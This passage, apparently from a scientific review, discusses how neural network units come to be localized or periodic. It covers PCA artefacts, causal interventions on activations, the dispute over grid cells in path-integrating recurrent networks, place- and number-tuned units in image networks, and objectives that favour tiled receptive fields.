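$$H = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The four new units respond as follows.

| Unit | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
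|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Every unit now responds with the same strength at every position, so none has a receptive field. The vectors for any two positions are still √2 apart, and a linear readout is still exact. Its weights were 1, 2, 3 and 4, and are now 5, −1, −2 and 0. At position 3, for example, the readout gives 2.5 − 0.5 + 1 + 0 = 3.

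Whether a code is localized depends on the axes chosen, such as a layer's neurons or an SAE's features, but the curve that the activations trace has the same shape whichever axes are used.

Neurons are a natural choice of axes because of ReLU, which would leave the original four units unchanged but turn every −0.5 in the table into zero. There is much less reason to prefer one set of axes in the residual stream. Apart from details of normalization, rotating the stream and undoing the rotation in the matrices that read from it would leave the network's outputs unchanged.

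The rotation also works in reverse. A researcher who started from units A to D and searched for axes with localized responses would find them. A dictionary method that favours sparse activity searches in this way, so the bumps it finds may partly reflect the bias toward sparsity. But the geometry limits what rotation alone can do. For example, no rotation narrows the cosine curves of a circle.

### Waves that PCA creates

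PCA plots of a continuous variable often show arcs and waves. These can appear even when nothing in the data oscillates, so they don't by themselves show that the code is periodic. Shinn (2023) describes this effect in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. Dyer and Kording (2023) attribute it to smoothness in time or space in their commentary on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. When neighbouring points are similar and distant ones aren't, a few slow waves account for most of the variance, so PCA finds them.

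A random walk is an extreme case, because each step goes in a random direction and the path has no structure beyond continuity. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) derives the position of the walk along the $k$-th principal component at step $t$ out of $n$:

$$x_k(t) = A_k \cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),$$

where $A_k$ is a constant for each component. The first component makes half a cycle, the second a full cycle and the third one and a half. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. Since $\cos 2u = 2\cos^2 u - 1$, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, and adding the third gives a twisting curve.

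When PCA is applied to a random walk through thousands of dimensions, the variance along component $k$ falls as $1/k^2$, so the first component holds about 61 percent of the total and the first six about 91 percent. PCA therefore yields a low-dimensional, twisting curve from such a walk. The plot shows that neighbouring points are similar, but it can't show that the curve serves a purpose in the network.

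Sine and cosine waves in a principal component analysis (PCA) are compatible with both a localized code and a periodic one. If each unit has a single bump and the bumps are evenly spaced around a ring, the similarity between two positions depends only on the distance between them, so the principal components are exact sine and cosine waves.

According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), phantom oscillations have a recognizable pattern in which each component has its own frequency and lower frequencies explain more variance. The paper argues that the structure in a network trained on nuclear physics data does not fit this pattern, partly because the first two components of the vectors for proton numbers separated even numbers from odd. This is a good argument because alternation between neighbours is the fastest oscillation possible, so smoothness alone would put it last.

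When the signature is ambiguous, other evidence is needed. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) treats the turning points in its PCA plots as meaningful only because they agree with an independent measure, the networks' loss on unfamiliar inputs. For a continuous variable, researchers can run PCA on random data with the same smoothness, or compare the full activation vectors directly. The full vectors are also better for detecting ringing, because discarding the higher components can itself make similarity fall, turn negative and rise again.

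### Decodable and used

All the checks so far test what information the activations contain, but the network's later layers may not use that information. Wu and colleagues reliably decoded a map of cities from 17 models, but they didn't intervene on the decoded directions, so their result isn't evidence that any of the models uses them to answer questions about geography.

Showing use requires changing the activations and watching the output. One option is to move the activations along the curve. To make a model treat a count of 42 as 60, Gurnee and colleagues would subtract the average activation for 42 and add the average for 60:

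$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_{60}.$$

If adding $\mu_{60}-\mu_{42}$ to the activations makes the model behave as though the count were 60, later layers use whatever differs between the two averages. Restricting the change to a small subspace ties the effect to the curve in that subspace. But this experiment cannot show that the code is localized, because $\mu_{60}-\mu_{42}$ is the same vector whichever axes describe it.

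Another option is to delete the subspace that contains the curve and compare the damage with that from deleting a random subspace of equal dimension. If deleting the curve's subspace does more damage, the model relies on something in it, but not necessarily the variable in question. Gurnee and colleagues warn that other features can share the same directions. A random subspace is also a weak control, because in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, a random six-dimensional subspace holds on average only 0.15 percent of a vector's squared length. A random subspace with as much variance as the deleted one would be a fairer control.

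In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is four months after June. The model answered 36.3 percent of them correctly. It represents the numbers involved partly as positions on circles. Fine-tuning on the right answers raised accuracy to 71.9 percent and sharpened the circles. Training the model only to sharpen the circles instead, with no reference to its answers, raised accuracy to 73.3 percent.

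They then copied the sharpened circles into the original model. Accuracy rose only to 37.3 percent, and copying a random subspace of the same dimension had the same negligible effect. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the original and fine-tuned activations differed most. Sharper circles were therefore not enough, and both kinds of training had changed something important outside them. The model may still use the circles, because the original model already had rougher versions of them.

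The relevant intervention for testing localization is to change a single unit. Suppose a decoder averages the centres of the ten overlapping units from the earlier example. Deleting the unit at 45 moves the estimate for 42 to about 40 and leaves the estimate for 75 almost unchanged. In the rotated code, however, deleting unit B changes the readout at all four positions, from 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5.

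Deleting a unit that is already silent changes nothing, though, so part of the local effect is guaranteed. Activating a unit where it is normally silent is more informative, as in the laser experiment on the fly's compass. If the true value is 75, adding a response of 1 at the unit for 45 lowers the decoder's estimate to 66. If the network then behaves as though the value had moved towards 45, it is using that unit as a sign of values near 45.

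Changing a single neuron can fail to steer a model even when the population it belongs to matters. Wu and colleagues found that fixing the value of the single most selective neuron degraded the text without introducing the concept, while adding a direction that involved many neurons did steer the model. They required that the direction for one concept favour its words over those of a paired concept, that the paired concept's direction do the reverse, and that random directions do neither. Adding more of a direction strengthened the effect at first, then weakened it as the output deteriorated. They therefore set the size of each addition as a fraction of the activation vector's length, which made it comparable across models.

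If a continuous variable is represented by units with overlapping receptive fields, changing one unit should have only a weak effect, because its neighbours still indicate roughly the right value. Changing several neighbouring units together, in the proportions that a real value would produce, is a fairer test. But as the group grows, the intervention becomes more like moving the activations along the curve, and it provides less evidence about whether the individual units are the right ones.

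## Recurrent networks trained to track position

In path integration, an animal or a network updates its estimated position $\hat{x}_t$ from its velocity $v_t$ at each moment:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \hat{x}_t + v_t\,\Delta t.$$

A network can track position by summing its velocity over time, but every error in the velocity stays in the sum, so the estimate drifts. Several groups have trained recurrent networks on this task to find out whether units like grid cells appear.

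A recurrent network holds a vector of activity $h_t$, updates it from its previous value and the latest input, and produces an output $y_t$:

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, v_t), \qquad y_t = G(h_t).$$

To train the network, a program simulates a walk through an arena, feeds the velocities to the network one step at a time and compares each output with a target calculated from the true position. It then uses backpropagation through time to compute how each weight in $F$ and $G$ contributed to the errors over the walk, and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. Researchers choose the form of the target, and most of the dispute described below is about that choice.

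A network could track position with just two units, each adding up the movements along one axis, and the activity of both would be monotonic in position. If a trained network has localized or periodic units instead, something besides the task must have favoured them.

### Coordinates as targets

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 units to output the simplest target, a simulated animal's *x* and *y* coordinates, from its speed and direction. The loss was the squared error in the coordinates, plus penalties on large input and output weights and on the average squared activity of the units (a "metabolic cost"). The speed was zero for most of each 500-step walk (90 percent of the time, for example), so the networks had to hold a position for long stretches despite noise in their units.

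Cueva and Wei averaged each unit's activity at every location, which gives a two-dimensional tuning curve called a rate map. Some units had maps with several fields on a regular lattice. Others responded along a wall, in parallel bands or in irregular patches. The lattices tended to be rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones, whereas rats have triangular grids even in a square box. The network's lattices also had only a few periods and didn't come in a range of scales. Cueva and Wei classified the units by examining the maps, which makes their result hard to compare with later ones that use a numerical score.

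Nothing in the targets was localized or periodic, so the lattices were not copied from them. The lattices did depend on the noise and the metabolic cost, and no grid-like units appeared without the metabolic cost. This is probably because a monotonic unit can resist noise only by becoming very active at one end of the arena, which the metabolic cost penalises, whereas a repeating response can change steeply while staying small.

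### Place cells as targets

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a network to imitate place cells. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and forgets. It received forward speed and turning velocity as inputs. Its 128 units fed a layer of 512 linear units, which drove two sets of outputs representing place cells and head-direction cells.

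Before training, Banino and colleagues scattered place-cell centres $\mu_i$ at random over an arena 2.2 metres square. At position $x$, the target for place cell $i$ was

$$c_i(x) = \frac{e^{-\|x-\mu_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|x-\mu_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

The head-direction targets were similar bumps on a circle. The loss was the cross-entropy between outputs and targets, which is lowest when they match. The network also received the place-cell activity for its starting point. The outputs were localized because the network was trained to match localized targets, so any discovery concerns the 512 linear units, which had no targets of their own.

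The trained network was off by 16 cm on average after a 15-second walk, compared with 91 cm for an untrained one. To find grid-like units, Banino and colleagues used the gridness score, a measure from neuroscience. The first step is to slide a rate map over itself and record the correlation at each shift. For a hexagonal grid, this gives a central peak with six others around it. The resulting pattern is then correlated with rotated copies of itself. Rotating it by 60 or 120 degrees lines the peaks up again, while rotating it by 30, 90 or 150 degrees puts them in the gaps. The score is usually the lower of the correlations at the first two angles minus the highest of those at the other three.

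The threshold, 0.37, came from shuffled maps in which each firing field kept its shape but moved to a random place. It was the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, averaged over units, so about 26 of the 512 units should pass by chance, but 129 (25.2 percent) did. Their spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, much like the modules in a rat's brain. Another 10.2 percent of units resembled head-direction cells and 8.7 percent border cells, but only a few resembled place cells. Across 100 retrainings, an average of 23 percent of units were grid-like.

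The strength of this result depends on the baseline. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) cites work by Sorscher and colleagues in which the hexagonal patterns in Banino's network were indistinguishable from smoothed random noise. Smoothed noise is a stricter baseline because its bumps are already roughly evenly spaced.

Grid-like units also disappeared when Banino and colleagues removed dropout, which silences a random half of the linear units at every step. The targets themselves help to explain why. Expanding the square in $c_i(x)$ produces a factor that is the same for every cell and cancels, which leaves

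$$c_i(x) = \frac{e^{a_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{a_j(x)}}, \qquad a_i(x) = \frac{x\cdot\mu_i}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\mu_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Each $a_i$ is a weighted sum of the two coordinates plus a constant, so two monotonic units could produce every place-cell target exactly. Localized outputs therefore do not require localized or periodic units in the layer before them. However, dropout would set each of those two units to zero half the time. Dropout also makes individual units matter, because without it the linear layer, like the residual stream, has almost no preferred axes.

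Banino and colleagues then built the network into an agent that learned to find a goal in a maze. The agent kept a copy of the linear layer's activity from its last visit to the goal. When they replaced this copy with the activity from a random location, the agent went straight to that location and circled. This is good causal evidence that the agent used the population code. They also reported evidence that silencing the most grid-like quarter of the units in the goal copy did more harm than silencing a random quarter. This is weaker evidence that the grid pattern itself matters, since units with high grid scores may simply carry more information about position.

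### How bumps in the target become a grid

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, connected the training of these networks to pattern formation, the theory of how local interactions produce regular stripes and spots. Their place-cell targets had a central peak surrounded by a shallow trough. At a distance $d$ from the centre, such a target can be written as a difference of Gaussians:

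$$f(d) = \alpha_E e^{-d^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I e^{-d^2/2\sigma_I^2}.$$

A small number of hidden units can best reproduce the responses of many such targets by representing the targets' leading principal components. If the targets are evenly spread copies of one shape, these components are waves, and the variance along each wave is proportional to the square of the shape's Fourier transform at that wavelength. For a Gaussian, the longest waves have the most variance, which favours nearly uniform activity. Surrounding the Gaussian's peak with a trough weakens the longest waves, so an intermediate wavelength can dominate.

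Take a peak of width $\sigma_E = 12$ cm and a trough of width $\sigma_I = 24$ cm, with heights chosen so that the two have equal volume. Leaving out a constant, the Fourier transform at spatial frequency $k$ is

$$\tilde f(k) = e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}.$$

It is zero at $k=0$ and reaches its maximum where

$$k^2 = \frac{2\ln(\sigma_I^2/\sigma_E^2)}{\sigma_I^2-\sigma_E^2} = \frac{2\ln 4}{432} \approx 0.0064,$$

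which corresponds to a wavelength of 78 cm. Three such waves in directions 60 degrees apart add up to a hexagonal grid with neighbouring fields 91 cm apart. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing.

Waves in other directions could add up to a square lattice instead. In a later version of the theory, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), Sorscher and colleagues attribute the preference for hexagons to the constraint that firing rates cannot be negative.

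This derivation does not use velocity. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, point out that the 2019 paper also reported grid-like units in shallow autoencoders trained on the same targets without velocity input. So compressing the targets can produce grids whether or not the network integrates velocity.

### More than 11,000 networks

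Schaeffer and colleagues (2022) tested how often networks that learn path integration also develop grid cells. They trained over 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, activation function, optimizer, target and other settings. They counted a network as tracking position if its error was under 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above 0.8 for gridness. They concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids, which should have made grid cells more common.

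Most of the networks learned the task. Of those that did, fewer than 10 percent had any possible grid-like units, according to Schaeffer's own summary. The outcome depended on the target:

| Target | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| *x* and *y* coordinates | None |
| Distance and angle | None |
| Gaussian bumps | No more than in smoothed noise |
| Difference of Gaussians with equal heights | None |
| Difference of Gaussians with heights in the range the theory favours | One run in 1,086 surpassed the networks with difference-of-softmaxes targets |
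| Difference of softmaxes, all of one suitable width | In some runs |
| Difference of softmaxes with varied widths and several fields per cell | None |

Schaeffer and colleagues found that earlier papers from Sorscher's group described targets made from Gaussians of equal height, but that their code used a difference of softmaxes, which divides each Gaussian by its total over all the place cells before subtracting. This matters because two Gaussians of equal height cancel at the centre, leaving a trough with no peak. The single run that did well with a difference of Gaussians also seems to have been lucky, because two others with identical settings but different random seeds scored poorly.

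The result in the last row counts most against these networks as models of the brain. Schaeffer and colleagues gave each place cell one field plus a random number of others, averaging three, with widths from 6 cm to a metre. This arrangement is closer to what Eliav and colleagues found in flying bats than one field of standard size per cell would be. The networks still tracked position accurately, but they no longer developed grid cells.

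Almost all of the successful networks also lacked the multiple modules of real grid cells. They developed a single module, whose spacing grew with the width of the targets, as the calculation above predicts. One module leaves position ambiguous, so a network that still locates the animal to within 10 cm must get the missing information from units without a regular grid or from differences between fields.

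Differences between the experiments may explain why Schaeffer and colleagues found no grids with coordinate targets while Cueva and Wei did. Schaeffer and colleagues list dropout and penalties on weights among their settings, but not the penalty on activity that Cueva and Wei found essential. Schaeffer and colleagues' main score also measures hexagonal symmetry, so it would miss the rectangular lattices that Cueva and Wei found in square arenas. The large search by Schaeffer and colleagues shows that path integration alone seldom produces grid cells, but it doesn't cover every constraint that might produce them.

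### The reply

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that their theory predicted these failures. They argued that hexagonal grids emerge robustly under the conditions where the theory predicts them, and only under those conditions.

Two of the disagreements are about facts. The first is over how precisely the target width has to be set. Schaeffer states that changing the width from 12 cm to 11 or 13 cm eliminates the grids. According to Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023, the reply showed grids at all widths from 11 to 13 cm, in networks with 4,096 units instead of 1,024. Schaeffer and colleagues then repeated their own search with 4,096 units, over widths from 8 to 20 cm, and again found the grids highly sensitive to width, so network size doesn't explain the disagreement.

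Researchers also disagree about whether plain Gaussian targets can produce grids. Sorscher's group released code in which these targets produced square lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used an LSTM with 50 percent dropout, like Banino's network, and that the lattices vanished when they reduced the dropout or changed the learning rate or optimizer, though the network still tracked position. They also tried Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 cm in the simpler recurrent networks of the earlier papers and found no more grids than appear in smoothed noise.

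They also tested the prediction that non-negative firing favours hexagonal lattices. Switching to ReLU units raised scores for hexagonal symmetry, but it raised scores for square symmetry more, and the same networks contained both kinds of lattice.

Both sides accept that the shape of the target largely determines whether grids appear. Sorscher and colleagues think this successfully explains grid cells, while Schaeffer and colleagues object that the researchers chose the shape because it produces grids. In a peer review published with *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a survey of theories of grid cells, the reviewer distinguishes two uses of such models. If the biological constraints are known, the appearance of grid cells supports the proposed task, and if the task is known, a model can help identify the constraints. The reviewer says critics have faulted Sorscher and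 others for trying to do both at once with their networks. That criticism seems right, because if researchers can choose both the task and the target, the appearance of grids doesn't support either choice.

Resemblance to brain recordings doesn't settle the matter either. Networks with difference-of-softmaxes targets predicted the activity of cells in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. The method was linear regression from the network's units to the cells, and it has the same weakness as a probe with too many dimensions. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effective number of dimensions in each type of network by

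$$\frac{(\sum_r \lambda_r)^2}{\sum_r \lambda_r^2},$$

where $\lambda_r$ is the variance along principal component $r$. Networks with more dimensions predicted the mouse cells better. They called this correlation preliminary in 2022, and later cited similar results from other groups for macaque vision and human hearing.

### Training without place-cell targets

A direct way round the dispute is to constrain the network's internal code instead of choosing a target for its output. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) imposes a condition on distances. When the agent moves a short distance, its activity vector must move by a proportional amount, whatever the direction:

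$$\|h(x+dx)-h(x)\| = s\,\|dx\|.$$

The paper rescales the velocity input to achieve this, and reports that the condition was crucial for hexagonal patterns in several types of recurrent network. But the condition can't be sufficient, because two units that give the *x* and *y* coordinates also satisfy it. Something else, such as a limit on total activity, has to rule out that monotonic code.

Self-supervised training gives the network no position targets. The loss instead compares the network's own states. For instance, it can require that two routes to the same place end in the same activity and that different places have different activity. In 2023, Schaeffer and co-authors reported that a self-supervised network developed multiple modules of grid cells. The earlier networks trained on difference-of-softmaxes targets had almost never done so.

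In such a network, the periodic code can't be a compressed copy of place cells that the researchers supplied. But knowledge of grid cells still informed the choice of constraints. Schaeffer and colleagues had already listed, in 2022, five properties of the grid code that might together be enough to produce it: non-negative activity, a code that updates in the same way everywhere, a very large range, built-in error correction and information spread evenly across cells. Training on such constraints can show which ones are enough, but the result is not a prediction made without knowledge of grid cells.

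### Are the trained networks attractors?

Two of the tests for a continuous attractor, persistence without input and recovery after a disturbance, are easy to state for a trained network. With zero velocity, there should be a steady state $h^*(x)$ for every position $x$, so that $F(h^*(x), 0) = h^*(x)$. Differentiating with respect to position gives

$$J\,\frac{\partial h^*}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial h^*}{\partial x},$$

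where $J$ is the matrix that describes how a small change in activity carries over to the next step. Changes along the surface of steady states therefore persist unchanged, with an eigenvalue of 1. All other changes should shrink. If they shrink by 10 percent per step, 12 percent of a disturbance remains after 20 steps. Persistence requires much finer tuning, because an eigenvalue of 0.999 instead of 1 would lose 39 percent of a displacement over a 500-step walk.

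A network can pass both tests without a localized code. For example, two units that add up the coordinates, along with other units whose activity decays, would form a continuous attractor with purely monotonic tuning. A localized bump of activity like the one in the fly's compass requires a more specific pattern of connections.

Cueva and Wei measured persistence indirectly, through output error. They trained their networks on walks of 500 steps and then ran them for at least 10,000 times as long. The average error and the rate maps of individual units remained stable. This was partly because the simulated animal changed direction at the walls to stay inside, and the network used the resulting change in its velocity input to correct its position estimate. Between contacts with the walls, the squared error grew roughly in proportion to time.

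A noisy attractor would drift in this way, but so would any system that adds up noisy movements, including the two coordinate units. Correction at the walls differs from an attractor's recovery because it relies on new information from outside. A direct test would push the hidden activity off the surface and check whether it returns, as Kim and colleagues did with a laser in the fly. Cueva and Wei did not include such a test.

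Cueva and Wei examined the connections in their network, which did not seem to resemble those that standard attractor models require. Sorscher and colleagues, by contrast, concluded in 2023 that their trained networks generalize published models of path integration. The two findings are compatible because the networks differed in their targets and activation functions. Cueva and Wei's network also had to produce border, band and irregular responses, while the standard models were built to produce only grids.

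## Place-tuned and number-tuned units in image networks, trained and untrained

The recurrent networks in the previous section received velocities as input, and most had targets that depended on position, so either could have contributed to the tuning of their units. Networks that classify photographs have neither, so if they also contain units tuned to place or number, finding such units isn't enough to show that a network navigates or counts.

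### Place-like units in networks that recognise objects

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, built a virtual laboratory and moved a camera around a square area inside it. They took pictures in 24 directions from each point on a 17 by 17 grid, which gave 6,936 views. They fed these to three networks designed to recognise objects in photographs. Two of them, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. The third, ViT-B/16, is a transformer that works on images. Luo and colleagues tested each network both after training on photographs and with random weights.

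They then classified the units by criteria from neuroscience. For place, they averaged a unit's activation over all headings at each location and looked for fields that covered more than 10 pixels of the resulting map but less than half the environment. For head direction, they measured how strongly a unit favoured one heading. A border-like unit had to respond clearly more strongly along one wall than in the centre. Many units in the trained VGG-16 met at least one criterion, and most of the units had mixed tuning, often to both place and heading. Networks with random weights also contained place-like, border-like and direction-like units.

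The place criterion is lenient. If a pixel is one point of the grid, a field can cover anything from 3.5 to 50 percent of the floor. Averaging over headings also hides how much a unit's response depends on heading. A unit that responds in one small area, and only when the camera faces north, still has a field in the averaged map, at one twenty-fourth of its true height. Such a unit may simply detect a window frame at a certain size and position in the picture.

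Luo and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the activations, using views from as few as 30 percent of the locations, and tested them on the rest. The probes recovered position, heading and distance to the nearest wall much better than chance, even from untrained networks, although the untrained VGG-16 did somewhat worse than the trained one. The chance baselines, guessing at random and always choosing a middle value, don't use the images, so the comparison doesn't show how much better probes do on a network's activations than they would on raw pixels. Because views change gradually as the camera moves, even a network with random weights should preserve some information about position.

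### Removing the place-like units

To test whether the tuned units mattered, Luo and colleagues ranked them by how well they met each criterion, removed the highest-ranked ones and fitted new probes to the rest. Removing even a large proportion barely worsened decoding, and removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original probes worsened decoding more, but the remaining units still allowed some decoding. They concluded that position is spread widely over the network and that the place-like units have no special role in representing it.

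The first conclusion follows from the results, but the second is harder to establish because a purely localized code could also pass the test. If we delete the units centred at 5, 25, 45, 65 and 85 from the first section's ten overlapping units, we lose the unit that responds most to 42, but the weighted average of the other five centres is still 41.6. A decoder therefore loses very little, even though every unit in the code was localized. Fitting a new probe after each removal makes the test even easier to pass, since the new weights can compensate for the missing units, so the test measures what information is left rather than what the network had been using.

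eLife published three reviews alongside *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, and its assessment called the findings important but the evidence incomplete. One reviewer noted that few units were tuned to place regardless of heading, though these most closely match many place cells in the brain, and that the published examples were more weakly tuned than real cells. The same reviewer considered linear decoding from many units a weak test and wanted to see the units removed from a network that was navigating.

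Another reviewer objected that spatial cells in rodents stay tuned to location in darkness. Grid cells, as described earlier, keep their spacing in the dark. An image network without memory could not do this, because every view would be the same black picture and the network would respond the same way everywhere.

Luo and colleagues replied that they meant their networks as null models, which show what the usual criteria will find in a system with no spatial purpose, and not as models of the brain. The result is useful for that purpose and holds for several architectures, but a null model has to be compared with the data it is meant to explain. To show that place cells are by-products of vision, researchers would have to find that real cells are no more sharply tuned, and no less dependent on the view, than units in these networks. The reply included plans to blur the images to match rodent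 vision and to vary the room, which would address part of this.

One reviewer noted that they did not look for grid cells. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) did, and it included image classification as a non-spatial comparison, using a network with four layers of 256 units. But its navigation networks had 256 place cells and 12 head-direction cells as targets, so the dispute over supplied targets applies to them too.

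### The same pictures in sparse and dense codes

The place-like units in Luo's networks were an unintended result of the architecture and images. Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024), in *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, produced such units with a single term in the loss function. They trained autoencoders, which compress an input and then rebuild it, on pictures from four virtual environments, using a hidden layer of 1,000 units. The pictures came in random order and without positions, so the networks could not learn from the sequence of views along a path.

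A "dense" version only had to rebuild the pictures. A "sparse" version also had to keep its hidden units from responding together. For a batch of $m$ pictures $X$, their reconstructions $\hat X$ and the hidden activations $Z$ of $n$ units, the loss was

$$\frac{1}{m}\|X-\hat X\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{mn}\|I - Z^{\mathsf T}Z\|_F .$$

Each entry of $Z^{\mathsf T}Z$ is the product of two units' activations, summed over the batch. The penalty pushes this matrix towards the identity $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The diagonal entries can all be one only if every unit is active to the same overall extent. If activations can't be negative, the other entries can all be zero only if no two units are ever active for the same picture. The penalty therefore directly favors separate receptive fields.

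Most units in the sparse version had one or two compact place fields, while many units in the dense version responded almost everywhere. Linear probes recovered position equally well from both. The versions differed only in how their units encoded position, much as in the earlier example of a localized code and its rotated copy, although here training produced the two codes separately.

Amil and colleagues then examined what the place-like units responded to. They used an existing image model, CLIP, to turn each picture into a vector that reflects its content, and projected these vectors onto a two-dimensional map. For each unit, they outlined the pictures on this map that drove it above half its maximum. The sparse units' outlines together covered the whole map with little overlap, while the dense units' outlines tended to overlap much more. The sparse units therefore divided up the space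 of pictures, and because pictures taken near each other look alike, many of these divisions also corresponded to compact regions of the floor.

An experiment with sound supports this reading. When the inputs were tones instead of pictures, the sparse units tiled the range of frequencies, and when some frequencies were more common in training, the fields clustered around them. The units also kept their place fields in environments the autoencoder had never seen, and position could be decoded about as well, so the autoencoder did not need to learn a particular room to have place fields there.

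This result complicates the use of SAEs to search a network, because a sparsity term alone determined whether the hidden units looked like place cells. The SAEs described earlier use a different penalty, but they also favour units that are rarely active.

### Units tuned to number

Number is a simpler variable than place. Humans and animals can judge roughly how many items they see without counting, and their brains contain "number neurons", each of which responds most to a preferred number of items. *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder, 2019) reported units of the same kind in a network trained only to recognise objects. According to the university's press release on idw, a German science news service, the units' responses resembled those of number neurons in animals and humans. Nieder said in the release that the finding could explain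 why newborns and untrained animals have a number sense.

That explanation has a gap, because the network had learned from photographs and a newborn has seen very little. A paper by Kim and colleagues (2021), separate from the fly study described earlier, fills the gap by reporting number-tuned units in untrained networks. But if random weights are enough, then learning to recognise objects doesn't create the tuning, though it may sharpen it.

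A small example shows how tuning to number can arise without learning. Suppose a picture contains $n$ dots of equal size. One unit adds up their brightness and responds with $a = n$. Another does the same but has a threshold, so it responds with $b = \max(0, n-4)$. Both are monotonic. A unit in the next layer that receives $a$ with weight 1 and $b$ with weight −2 responds with

$$\max(0,\ a - 2b).$$

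For one to eight dots this gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, a bump that peaks at 4. Any weight below −1, not just −2, makes the response fall after the fourth dot, and a different threshold moves the peak. Random weights will produce many such combinations in a large layer, and some of the resulting units will peak in the middle of the range.

The unit in this example is really tuned to brightness, and it would respond differently to four larger dots. Keeping the total area of the dots constant removes that cue but leaves another, the combined length of their outlines. This length grows with the square root of the number of dots, so sixteen dots have twice the outline of four. Showing that a unit responds to number itself, as Nasr and colleagues claim, therefore requires several sets of pictures in which different visual properties vary.

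Grouping units by their preferred number can also create the appearance of tuning, as sorting can in a heat map. The average curve of all units that prefer 4 will peak at 4 because the units were chosen for that preference. An untrained network has no random noise, but its responses still vary from picture to picture. With only a few pictures for each number, a unit that happens to respond to one arrangement of four dots will look like a detector of four, so the tuning has to be confirmed on new pictures.

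If the tuning in an untrained network passes these checks, it is real but explains little about why a trained network has it. The important comparison is how many tuned units each network has, how wide their tuning curves are, and how stable the tuning is when the dots change in size and spacing. Language models also contain neurons tuned to number, but those respond to written numerals, so their input has no property that increases with quantity as brightness does in the dot images.

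### Why tiling can be the best solution

Random networks can produce scattered bump-shaped tuning curves, but this doesn't explain why training should produce a regular tiling. In *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, Sengupta, Tepper and colleagues (2018) found that tiling is the optimal solution to an objective that has no term for tiling or for the variable being tiled.

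Their layer turns each input vector $x_t$ into an output vector $y_t$ whose entries cannot be negative. The outputs are chosen to maximise

$$\sum_{t,t'} (x_t\cdot x_{t'}-\alpha)\; y_t\cdot y_{t'}, \qquad y_t\ge 0,\quad \|y_t\|^2\le\beta .$$

The dot product $x_t\cdot x_{t'}$ measures how similar two inputs are, and $\alpha$ is a threshold. If the similarity is above $\alpha$, the sum rewards outputs that point the same way. If it is below $\alpha$, the sum penalises any overlap, so the layer does best by making $y_t\cdot y_{t'}$ zero. Vectors without negative entries have a zero dot product only when they have no active units in common, so only nearby inputs share active units.

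The constraint that values cannot be negative is essential because the sum depends only on dot products, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Without the constraint, a localized solution would be no better than a rotated one. The constraint rules out rotations that produce negative responses, such as the Hadamard rotation in the section on tests, and so makes the individual units meaningful axes.

The simplest case is a ring of inputs, $x=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$. The ring is symmetric, in that a rotation can carry any input to any other. Sengupta and colleagues proved that under such a symmetry at least one optimal solution consists of copies of a single tuning curve, shifted around the ring. It is then enough to find one curve $u(\theta)$. If we centre it at zero and fix its total squared activity, the objective becomes, up to a constant,

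$$\Big(\int u(\theta)\cos\theta\,d\theta\Big)^2-\alpha\Big(\int u(\theta)\,d\theta\Big)^2 .$$

The first term is large when activity is concentrated around the centre. For a positive $\alpha$, the second term penalises activity wherever it occurs. The best compromise is a cosine with its lower part cut off:

$$u(\theta)=A\,[\cos\theta-\cos\psi]_+ .$$

The unit is active only within an angle $\psi$ of its preferred direction. The threshold determines that angle through

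$$\alpha=\frac{\cos\psi\,(\psi-\sin\psi\cos\psi)}{2(\sin\psi-\psi\cos\psi)} .$$

Each field covers 180 degrees when $\alpha=0$, 120 degrees when $\alpha=0.45$ and 60 degrees when $\alpha=0.84$. The 180-degree fields are no narrower than the bumps that a ReLU makes from random directions through a circle. So similarity and non-negative activity alone give very broad fields, and narrow fields require a stricter threshold.

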